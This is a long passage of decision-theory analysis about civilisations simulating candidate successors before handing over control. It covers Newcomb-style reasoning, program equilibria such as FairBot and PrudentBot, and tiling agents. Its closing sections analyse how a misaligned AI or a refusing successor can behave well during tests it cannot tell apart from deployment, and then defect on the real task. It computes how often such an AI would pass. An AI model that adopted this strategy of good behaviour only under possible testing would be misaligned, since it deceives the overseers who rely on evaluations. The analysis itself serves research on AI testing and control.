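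General adoption of the rule and general refusal can therefore both sustain themselves. If everyone adopts the rule, each civilisation needs to run only about one simulation, about half of all civilisations are simulated, and cooperating is clearly worthwhile. If nobody adopts it, no civilisations are simulated, and one that cooperated anyway would search for a successor forever. Civilisations that are out of contact can't observe x and adjust, so each has to guess it, like the players in Bob Wolf's button game. They can be much more pessimistic than those players, because cooperating is worthwhile if little more than one civilisation in a hundred cooperates, whereas a single defector spoils the button game.

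These figures assume that insiders never run simulations of their own. If they do, each further level adds another insider per outsider, so p is 2/3 with two levels and 3/4 with three, but someone outside has to supply the computing for every level.

### Reasons to cooperate that do not depend on being inside

A civilisation that knows it is outside refuses under CDT, but it may still cooperate under evidential decision theory (EDT). Let B be the value it places on other civilisations releasing people like its own, and let r be how much its cooperation raises its estimate of the chance that they will. It cooperates when rB > c, whatever the value of p. If B is 0.5 and c is 0.05, cooperating has to raise the estimate by more than ten percentage points. But B is zero for a civilisation that cares only about its own future, since nobody can release a civilisation that is already outside.

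A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) compares whole policies. With one insider for each outsider, a policy of cooperating gains 0.8 for the insider and loses 0.05 for the outsider, so the agent cooperates in both positions. A follower of CDT takes the behaviour of other civilisations as given, so if it expects them to refuse, it refuses too. A follower of UDT may still cooperate, because it considers what would happen if every agent that reasons as it does adopted the rule. If such agents make up more than one or two per cent of civilisations, the gains from all of them adopting it outweigh the losses.

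This reasoning is less clear-cut when the choice determines whether there are any insiders at all. Suppose a civilisation is sure that all others will choose as it does. If they all refuse, nobody runs simulations, and the civilisation can expect the 0.9 that outsiders get by acting alone. If they all cooperate, it has about an even chance of being inside, with a 90% chance of release if so, and can expect about 0.88. For a follower of EDT, refusing is slightly better news, because it would show that the civilisation is outside. A follower of UDT has to decide whether to add up the results for everyone who would follow the policy, which favours cooperating, or to average them, which slightly favours refusing. With an error-free test, the 0.88 would rise to about 0.93, and cooperating would be better on either method.

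### A causal argument for taking one box

The inequality also applies to Newcomb's problem, where CDT is supposed to favour taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post, argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, because an agent could base its choice on any part of its mind that the predictor failed to model. Such a predictor scans the agent and runs a copy of it in a fake version of the problem. It fills the opaque box according to the copy's choice, and only then shows the boxes to the original. The copy's choice therefore causes the prediction without any backward causation. Neither the copy nor the original knows which it is, so each has to allow for being the copy.

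The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the payoffs at even odds. Taking one box loses $1,000 if the agent is real, and it gains the real agent $1,000,000 if the agent is a simulation. On average it is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so a follower of CDT takes one box. For a follower of EDT the advantage is $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. It is up to twice as large because each version's choice is also evidence about the other's.

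The forum post extends the argument to a counterfactual mugging with a prize of $1,000,000. If the predictor runs its simulation only on heads, an agent asked for $100 is either the real agent after tails or a simulated one after heads. If these are equally likely, paying gains $499,950 on average, so an agent following CDT pays, although CDT is usually said to refuse.

The argument works only if the predictor simulates the agent. Neal imagines a predictor that is right about a town's residents 80% of the time, perhaps because it has their church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The residents can't change what is in the box by choosing differently, and Neal thinks they should clearly take both boxes. A candidate whose evaluator judges it by its early history is in the same position.

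Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The agent is then real with probability 1/4, and a simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. If every version takes one box with probability s, the advantage of taking one box is

(3/4) × 2s(1 − s) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

The best policy is to take one box about 99.98% of the time, which earns eight cents more than always taking one box. But when s is 0, the advantage is −$250. If every version expects the others to take both boxes, no simulated version can change the majority alone, so taking both boxes is also a stable outcome. An evaluator that ran a candidate's decision several times and used the majority result could keep the candidate refusing in the same way.

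Simulation can also support cooperation between two agents. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that simulates a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs before they play it. The simulated programs first watch a simulation of their own, and this repeats until the device stops running new simulations. If there were only one simulation, the programs that watched it would know they were real, and both would defect. With many levels, no program can tell whether there is another level above it.

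Let g be the probability that the device runs a further simulation each time. A program about to choose then has a 1 − g chance of being real. Suppose that both programs cooperate unless they have seen a defection on a lower level. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating gives a program 3. Defecting gives it 4 if it is real and 1 if it is simulated, because the levels above will retaliate. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − g) + g, or g ≥ 1/3. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. It also has the same drawbacks, since mutual defection remains stable and one program could force the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

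### Whether adjusted beliefs lead to the best plan

Many agents whose choices depend on one another don't run simulations. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) asks whether an agent that follows CDT could still arrive at the policy that looks best in advance by believing that it might be one of the things that depend on its choice.

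The first case is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The agent can model it as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. The agent might then be in one of three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. *Halfers* give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and divide the tails half equally between its two positions, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. *Thirders* give each position equal weight, so theirs is 1/3. Either way, a follower of CDT takes one box, with an expected advantage of $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

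In a harder case, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice, forgets the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion rises along a curve as Dorothea's does, from 1/6 if Dorothea is certain to defect to 5/6 if she is certain to cooperate. The curve matches what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times and then copied the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as though Theodora ran six simulations of her in all, which gives her a 1/7 chance of being real. With these beliefs, CDT allows her to cooperate about 88% of the time (for an expected payoff of roughly 2.19), to cooperate about 36% of the time (roughly 1.68), or always to defect (roughly 2.08). The first is the best policy available to her, and the second is the worst.

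Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is always among the acceptable ones if the behaviour of others depends smoothly on the agent's policy. Their method gives each position s a credence proportional to

ρ(s) × E[#(s)]

where E[#(s)] is the expected number of times that the position comes up, and ρ(s) is a weight reflecting how strongly behaviour there responds to small changes in the agent's policy. A follower of CDT with these beliefs accepts exactly those policies at which the slope of the expected payoff is zero or negative in every direction. The highest peak meets this condition, but so do lower peaks and the bottom of a valley, which is how Dorothea's worst policy got in. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) had already found that such a condition was necessary but not sufficient for the best policy, in a class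 of problems where the agent has no memory.

Finding the best acceptable policy can be hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a given payoff or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. Policies acceptable to CDT are easier to find with standard optimisation methods, but a civilisation that adopts the first one it finds may end up with general refusal.

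The guarantee also fails if behaviour changes abruptly. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. A reasonable theory, in their sense, gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to positions that cannot occur. A handover test can involve this kind of abrupt change if the evaluator releases only candidates whose chance of cooperating is above 95%, so the proof does not cover such a test. The change is smooth if the evaluator instead releases candidates in proportion to their chance of cooperating.

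Dorothea's beliefs are also somewhat backwards, because nobody is simulating her and her main reason for believing otherwise is that the belief leads to good choices. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything bound to act exactly as it does, but a committed two-boxer can refuse. The civilisation has better grounds for being uncertain whether it is simulated, since simulated civilisations really exist if others follow the rule.

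### Agents that care only about their own level

A simulated agent in Newcomb's problem never gets any money, so it has no reason to take one box unless it cares about its real counterpart. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail because it assumes the agent does care. Neal agrees that an agent with no such concern should choose as though it were real, and so take both boxes under CDT, but he doubts that this attitude is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future. This argument seems too quick. We might care about our future selves because they will develop from us, and the real agent does not develop from its simulation.

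The handover argument mostly avoids this difficulty, because the evaluator rewards the simulated civilisation itself. A selfish simulated civilisation wants to be released. So does one that cares only about the unsimulated world, since it gives up nothing it values by handing over a simulated planet and would gain a real one on release. Kovarik and colleagues assume that their programs care only about the real world, and they note that this makes some other inducements useless. For example, in a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, a villain called Dr. Evil is told that simulated copies of him will be tortured if they don't cooperate. That threat wouldn't influence an agent that doesn't care what happens in simulations.

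The argument fails for a civilisation that cares only about the world it now lives in, simulated or not. Release is worth nothing to it, so V is zero and it has no reason to follow the rule, whatever the value of p. A civilisation that wants to get out but also minds losing control of its simulated world loses c whether or not it is simulated, so the condition becomes p(a − f)V > c. In the example, this raises the threshold only from about 5.9% to 6.25%.

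### How to count simulated observers

The value of 1/2 for p came from counting every agent equally. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls this simple counting naive and considers the complexity of the worlds instead. The causal case for cooperating can hold even if insiders are given much less weight than outsiders. If each insider counts for a fraction w of an outsider, the odds of being inside are w to 1, and cooperating is still the better choice in the example as long as w exceeds 1/16.

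Uncertainty about whether anyone runs simulations at all is harder to deal with. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) treats the absence of simulations as a single rival hypothesis, whether civilisations are unable or unwilling to run them. Let q be the prior probability that enough civilisations follow the rule to produce one insider per outsider, and suppose that otherwise there are no insiders. A thirder gives extra weight to the hypothesis with more observers and sets p at q/(1 + q). A halfer keeps the prior unchanged and sets p at q/2. If q is 10%, p is 9.1% for the thirder and 5% for the halfer. The threshold is about 5.9%, so under CDT the thirder cooperates and the halfer refuses.

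In this example the thirder's choice matches the best advance plan. Under a policy of cooperating, the outsider loses 0.05 for certain, and with probability q there is also an insider that gains 0.8. The policy therefore has a positive expected payoff if q exceeds 6.25%, which is also the point at which the thirder starts to cooperate. The halfer cooperates only once q reaches 11.8%. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves more generally that if the payoffs from separate occasions add up, a thirder that follows CDT gets the highest expected payoff, while a halfer gives too little weight to outcomes in which it has to choose many times.

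This doesn't prove that thirding is correct, because the advance calculation counts each extra insider as an extra beneficiary and so already favours hypotheses with more observers. The match also depends on the decision theory. A follower of EDT treats its choice as evidence of what all its counterparts do, so if it also gives extra credence to worlds with more counterparts, it counts them twice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halfing. In the example, a follower of EDT that cared equally about insiders and outsiders would start to cooperate at 6.25% if it were a halfer, which matches the advance plan, but at about 3% if it were a thirder.

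## Predicting a successor that is itself predicting others

The calculations above assumed a test that can tell conditional cooperators from other candidates. The obvious test, running the candidate until it decides what to do with a candidate of its own, never finishes. The candidate can't apply the rule until it has run its own candidate, which must first run another, and so on.

Exact simulation also limits the size of successors, as the reader who brought up CooperateBot pointed out. A simulated civilisation uses less computing power than its simulator, and the candidates it simulates use less still. If each civilisation can spare a tenth of its computing power for the one it simulates, the third one down runs on a thousandth of the original. Eventually the chain reaches a civilisation that has too little computing power to simulate anyone, and exact simulation only passes control to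 smaller civilisations.

### Making up the results

Christiano thought that the evaluator could skip the lower levels. It would let its candidates set up a simulation and then show them made-up results. Simulating someone who believes they have seen a computation's output takes about as much computing power as simulating a brain, however large that computation would have been. The evaluator could test many different results on individuals and groups. It could also recruit some of the simulated people to explain how their society makes important decisions.

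The evaluator could learn a lot about whether a society follows the handover rule from a few kinds of result. It could give one copy of the society evidence that its candidates are conditional cooperators, and give other copies evidence that their candidates are unconditional cooperators or refusers. A society that follows the rule would release only the conditional cooperators.

The reader objected that this is still extrapolation. A society ready to choose a successor has already run many simulations and experiments, and their results have shaped its thinking. The evaluator therefore can't run everything honestly up to the final decision and fake only the last step. If the decision depends on twenty earlier yes-or-no results, there are about a million combinations, and the evaluator has to judge which of them the society would really have seen. The reader thought that understanding alien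 societies well enough to do this might be as hard as solving alignment.

The reader saw a hint of a solution in logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to the results of computations before running them. But the number of useful data points grows at best with the logarithm of the size of the computation, so going from a million steps to a trillion at most doubles the number of data points.

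Christiano's answer works better for the final choice than for the history that led to it. An evaluator can watch what a society does with a given result but has to guess what kind of society all the earlier results would have produced.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a simpler version of the regress. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

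Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the field in an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026). He describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between taking 1 for oneself and giving 3 to the other player, which produces exactly the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. If a player cooperates with probability p and its opponent with probability q, the player can expect

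1 − p + 3q

Cooperating always costs 1, so it pays only if it makes the opponent sufficiently more likely to cooperate.

The oldest solution, which several authors found independently from the 1980s onwards, is the strictest form of *CliqueBot*. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. CliqueBot avoids the regress because it compares code instead of predicting behaviour. But an extra space in one copy makes both defect. Civilisations that evolved separately will never match exactly, so nobody would be released under this rule.

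Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, proved that programs of this type can sustain almost any bargain in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. The first player would lose by deviating, because the second player's program would then always defect. A stable bargain can therefore be unfair, and Oesterheld has mixed feelings about the theorem because it allows so many bad outcomes.

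A program can depend less on exact wording if it reasons about what its opponent will do. *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to face the same regress as the civilisations, since each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. They avoid the regress because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

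Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate. No real program can search forever, but Andrew Critch showed that the result still holds if each program checks all proofs up to a long enough length, even if the two limits differ.

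The result depends on which outcome the programs try to prove. If a program defects when it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, the same argument proves that two copies of it both defect. Similarly, if a civilisation released every candidate except proven refusers, and reasoned this way about a copy of itself, both would refuse, even though the policy might look generous.

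*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) offers some support for defecting unless one finds a proof of cooperation. It works out the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can choose among twelve programs, one of which, DupocBot, follows this rule. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and one such equilibrium has both players using only DupocBot.

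However, proofs are hard to obtain outside mathematics. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Proving anything about a society would be at least as hard.

### Copying the opponent's move

A program can simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move without having to prove anything. But two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* (2019) solves this problem. It cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

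Suppose ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain has 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average, made up of the real program and 19 nested simulations. About one chain in twenty-two is longer than 60 runs. The last run cooperates outright, and each run above it copies the one below, so the real program cooperates too. Both players therefore get 3.

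A program that always defects does worse. Its opponent cooperates only in the 5% of cases where it doesn't look, so the defector gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15. Defecting some of the time doesn't help either. Against a program that cooperates with probability p, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and the other player can expect

1 − p + 3(0.05 + 0.95p) = 1.15 + 1.85p

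which is highest when p is 1. The same holds for any ε below two thirds. With an ε of 0.5, a chain has only two runs on average and an unconditional defector gets 2.5, still less than 3. But the ε-grounded FairBot itself then gets only 0.5 against that defector, compared with 0.95 when ε is 0.05. A small ε is worth its extra runs where defectors are common.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, found it wasteful to go back and forth so many times to reach an obvious result. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and work out the answer without running anything. This is close to Christiano's idea of making up the results, except that the compiler's results would match those of a real run.

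The simulating and proving programs can also cooperate with each other. One version of FairBot cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove about an ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so both cooperate. Civilisations with different methods of prediction might recognise each other in the same way, which is an advance on CliqueBot.

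Both kinds of FairBot also cooperate with CooperateBot, the agent that the handover rule most needs to exclude. *PrudentBot*, another proof-based program, avoids this by checking how its opponent treats a program that always defects. If the opponent cooperates with that program, PrudentBot defects. To confirm that FairBot defects against that program, PrudentBot has to rule out FairBot finding a false proof that the program cooperates. This requires assuming that FairBot's formal system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore needs a stronger system than FairBot's.

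If cooperating with an agent meant handing it the world, even PrudentBot could let the world end up with a refuser. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including refusers. Any fixed number of levels of checking has the same problem.

Oesterheld also doubts that exploiting CooperateBot is always wise. A player might choose a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. An opponent that meets CooperateBot may therefore be in a simulation run by the second program, which will defect against it if it defects. A civilisation with a naive candidate could have the same worry, but an evaluator that follows the conditional rule should still turn the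 candidate away.

### Repeated games inside a simulation

The ε-grounded FairBot in effect plays Tit for Tat in its head, with the outright cooperation as its first move. The recursive joint simulation that Kovarik and colleagues propose, in which programs watch simulations of their own game before they play, has an exact link to repeated games. The deepest pair of programs has seen nothing, like players in the first round. The pair above has seen one result, like players in the second round. If the device runs each further simulation with probability g, the real pair is on level n, counting from the bottom, with probability (1 − g)gⁿ⁻¹. Only the real pair's moves count, so a program can expect

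(1 − g)(u₁ + gu₂ + g²u₃ + …)

where uₙ is its payoff from the moves on level n. This is also the average payoff in an infinitely repeated game whose players value each round at g times the one before. Every strategy earns the same in both games, so both have the same equilibria.

Kovarik and colleagues give the device a 1% chance of refusing to simulate, so g is 0.99, far above the one third needed for cooperation in the earlier example. They also show that the equivalence holds from the point of view of a program that doesn't know which level it is on.

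The two players in this setup watch the same simulation, and players who run separate simulations are more limited. An ε-grounded FairBot can start only one simulation per run. With two opponents and an ε of 0.05, each run would start 1.9 new simulations on average, so the tenth level would have about 600. A civilisation that considers several candidates, each with several candidates of its own, has the same problem.

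Cooper and colleagues solve it with a shared list of random numbers. Each program checks the first number and stops if it is below ε. Otherwise it deletes that number and passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates. All the branches then stop at the same depth, so a program can simulate several opponents and look back over several rounds. With a shared list, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure against a hostile group, which is nearly everything Tennenholtz's brittle programs could sustain.

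One of their examples shows why looking back matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11, and player 1's penalty still leaves it with 8. To bring player 2 below 6, player 3 has to defect as well, which leaves player 2 with 5. If player 1 simulates only one opponent and sees it defect, it can't tell whether that opponent defected unprovoked or was punishing the other.

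A handover test can go wrong in the same way. A candidate that rejects a candidate of its own may be a refuser, or a conditional cooperator that has found a refuser. If only one civilisation in ten follows the rule, a conditional cooperator will reject nine candidates out of ten, so an evaluator that copied the candidate's decision would reject most of the civilisations it wanted. The evaluator needs to know what the candidate saw, and Christiano's made-up results help because the evaluator chooses them.

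Isolated civilisations have no shared list of random numbers. They can't use the digits of π, because a simulated civilisation that received a shortened list would notice that the first digits were missing. Without a shared list, each program plays out a different imaginary game. One player may then see a third defect while another doesn't, so the two fail to punish it at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without the list, simulation alone can't sustain every bargain in Tennenholtz's theorem. It can sustain them all if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The payoff 1 − p + 3q is such a sum, so the missing list may matter little for a handover that resembles this Prisoner's Dilemma.

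### Paying to look

In a handover, only the evaluator can simulate the other agent, and doing so takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this one-sided case with an example about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and the company split. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to lose her money and declines, so neither side gains anything.

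Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. She would like to save the fee, and the company would like to cheat her if she does. In the new equilibrium, the company instructs the AI to defect 7% of the time. Simulating then saves Alice 7% of $100,000 on average, exactly what it costs. She simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. A company that defects gets $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as it gets by cooperating. Alice gains

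0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

and the company gains $25,000.

If the fee falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The company responds by defecting only 1% of the time, and Alice's gain rises to $23,750. At a fee of $20,000, her gain disappears. The equilibrium in which she walks away exists at all these fees, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

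An evaluator in Alice's position would not test every candidate. If it did, no candidate would have a reason to defect, and the tests would be wasted. So some bad successors get through even when the tests are always accurate. In Alice's case, about 1.2% of the dealings end in theft.

Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In another of Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the simulator picks a row, the other player picks a column, and the simulator's payoff comes first:

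| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the column player, so without simulation the simulator picks Down and gets 2. If the column player knows it will be simulated, it can commit to Right, and the simulator's best response is then Up, which gets it only 1. A candidate that knows its evaluator can read its intentions might similarly commit to terms that are worse for the evaluator. In other games, simulation leaves both players worse off, because the simulated player will cooperate only if it can keep something private.

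All of this assumes that simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a robot whose choices are partly random, so simulation reveals only its chance of cooperating. In their trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so she breaks even when it cooperates 83.3% of the time. Once she has paid to simulate, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least that often, and its owner has no reason to make it cooperate more. But Alice then can't recover the simulation fee, so she stops simulating and cooperation collapses.

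Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose that under this option she gains $10,000 or loses $25,000, and the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. The two options are worth the same to her when

20p − 100(1 − p) = 10p − 25(1 − p)

which gives p = 75/85, or about 88.2%. If the robot cooperates less often than this, she switches to partial trust, which its owner doesn't want. At 88.2% she can expect nearly $5,900, enough to cover a fee of $2,000.

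The collapse is a worry for handovers because Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never helps when the simulated player can see the simulator's move before acting. A successor is in that position, since it can see that it has received a world. An evaluator controls the random events in its own simulation, but it can't predict those that will follow the release. It could hand over only part of its world, but this would work only if the successor mistook that part for the whole.

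### A standard that can only tighten

PrudentBot checks what its opponent does but not whom that opponent would accept, so unwanted agents can get through. A rule for accepting successors has to cover their successors too, and all those that follow. *Tiling agents* research studies how an AI can build a successor at least as capable as itself and still be sure that its goals will survive. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, reduces the problem to a program X that must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, as does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on without end. X can also find out whether any given statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

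X could win by refusing all successors, or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but these rules are too narrow. It could instead accept Y if arithmetic proves that Y is a winner, but then it couldn't accept itself, because proving that X wins would require arithmetic to prove its own reliability.

Under a looser rule, X accepts Y if arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This rule makes X accept everyone. Suppose the statement has a proof. Then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, the statement is true. Arithmetic can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. This argument works for any Y, and it uses the same reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate.

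A better rule, which one of the post's readers suggested by email, is to accept Y only if arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts no successor that X would reject. X can accept itself, since it accepts nobody that it would reject. X would have accepted everyone that Y accepts, so they also say yes to chocolate and accept no successor that X would reject. Provided that arithmetic proves only true statements, every successor in the line will say yes to chocolate.

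For civilisations, the goal might be to use the world well. The rule then prevents a chain of successors that starts with PrudentBot from ending in a refuser. CooperateBot accepts successors that X would reject, so X rejects CooperateBot. FairBot accepts CooperateBot, so X rejects FairBot too.

The rule has two drawbacks. First, the standard can get stricter from one successor to the next but never looser. If a wise successor discovered a good kind of civilisation that X would have rejected, the successor could not accept that civilisation without breaking the rule that let the successor in. Second, the rule lets in refusers, as the simplest version of the handover rule did. To keep them out, X would have to require that Y accept everyone X would accept. X and Y would then need the same standard, which brings back the problem of groups that turn each other away over small differences.

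### From programs to civilisations

The programs show that differently built agents can recognise each other by their conduct, and that an agent can predict another predictor without an infinite computation, as long as the chain of predictions eventually stops. Arranging for it to stop is harder for a civilisation. With an ε of 0.05, an evaluator would release one candidate in twenty without testing it. If 10% of candidates were conditional cooperators and a perfect test identified them the rest of the time, 31% of the worlds would still go to the wrong successors. To get this below 5%, ε would have to be under 0.6%, and a chain would have about 170 levels on average, each smaller than the last. A civilisation would do better to replace most of those levels with Christiano's made-up results and accept the uncertainty that comes with them.

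Imperfect prediction can support cooperation. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace programs with adjustable numbers and find an exact threshold of mutual influence above which selfish learners move from defection towards cooperation. In a simple version with the payoffs used here, each extra percentage point of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 and raises it by 0.03 for every point by which the other player's cooperation rises in response. The player therefore gains overall if the response is more than a third of a point. An evaluator that can predict only part of a society's behaviour may still give that society enough reason to cooperate.

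A society can also make itself easier to predict. Oesterheld mentions work by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that treats institutions as partly readable programs, because they have laws, constitutions and standing commitments such as a refusal to negotiate with terrorists. A civilisation that publicly settled its rule for successors long in advance would be easier to predict than one that improvised.

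The biggest difference between a program game and a civilisation's situation is who makes the choice. In a program game, rational players choose which programs to submit, and the programs only run. CliqueBot doesn't calculate payoffs, and everyone submitting it is an equilibrium because no player would gain by submitting something else. No one submits a civilisation, so it has to decide for itself whether to follow a rule that an outsider would have been wise to give it. Oesterheld regards the relation between the outsider's point of view and the civilisation's as unsettled.

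## Telling cooperation from good behaviour during a test

Even a perfect simulation shows an evaluator only how a candidate behaves inside it. A refuser that wants to be released has good reason to hand over its simulated world during the test and then keep the real one. If every refuser does this, all candidates pass, and if conditional cooperators make up 10% of the pool, only 10% of released successors would be genuine cooperators. In the earlier model of control passing from one civilisation to the next, where each civilisation has a 50% chance of succeeding alone, this lowers the chance of a good outcome from about 95% to 53%.

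Tests can help against such refusers in two ways. *Screening* identifies the uncooperative candidates. *Disciplining* gets them to behave because any moment might be a test. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out how far each effect can go when a developer must decide whether to deploy an AI system it doesn't trust.

### Tests that look like the real thing

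In their model, the AI chooses between a good action and a bad one. An aligned AI always prefers the good action, and a misaligned one prefers the bad. The developer can't punish the AI or limit its options, but it can first run N tests that look exactly like the real task. It also imposes *imperfect recall*, so the AI forgets each test before the next begins. Restarting a program from the same saved state does this, and an evaluator could do the same with a simulated civilisation. The AI knows how the procedure works but can't tell whether the current task is real.

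A misaligned AI cares only about the real task. There it gets R from the bad action and −1 from the good one, and it gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. Suppose the developer deploys only an AI that takes the good action in every test. Since a misaligned AI can't tell the tasks apart, it has to take the good action with the same probability p in all of them, and it can expect

pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p]

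The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it gets from the real task. The best p is N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R at 9, this gives:

| Tests | Chance of behaving in each task | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

More tests make the AI behave better but also give it more chances to slip. Chen and colleagues prove that adding tests always lowers its chance of passing. The AI never behaves well more than 90% of the time, because deployment would be worth less than nothing to it if it did.

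A developer might accept a misaligned AI that behaves well about 90% of the time. If a good action gains the developer 1 and a bad one loses it 1, the developer breaks even when the AI behaves well half the time. It could therefore set the pass mark just below 90%. Over a long series of tests, a misaligned AI would behave well just often enough to pass, which would make it worth about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the developer. But this works only if the developer commits to the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, it will want to deploy the AI whatever the tests show, because even a misaligned AI is now worth having. An AI that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the developer can do no better than if it deployed only aligned AIs.

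Disciplining suits a job like programming, where an employer can tolerate an occasional bad result. But a successor's most important decision by far is what to do with its world. If each successor had a 10% chance of refusing, a chain of ten handovers would succeed only 35% of the time.

It matters a great deal whether the AI forgets earlier tests. If the AI remembers them, the developer can still keep it unsure whether it is being tested by drawing the number of tests at random, but must then deploy it after that many tests, even if the number is zero. Without that commitment, the scheme fails. At the last possible task, the AI knows that it has been deployed and takes the bad action. A developer that didn't trust the AI to begin with would stop before that task. The previous task then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier task in turn, back to the first.

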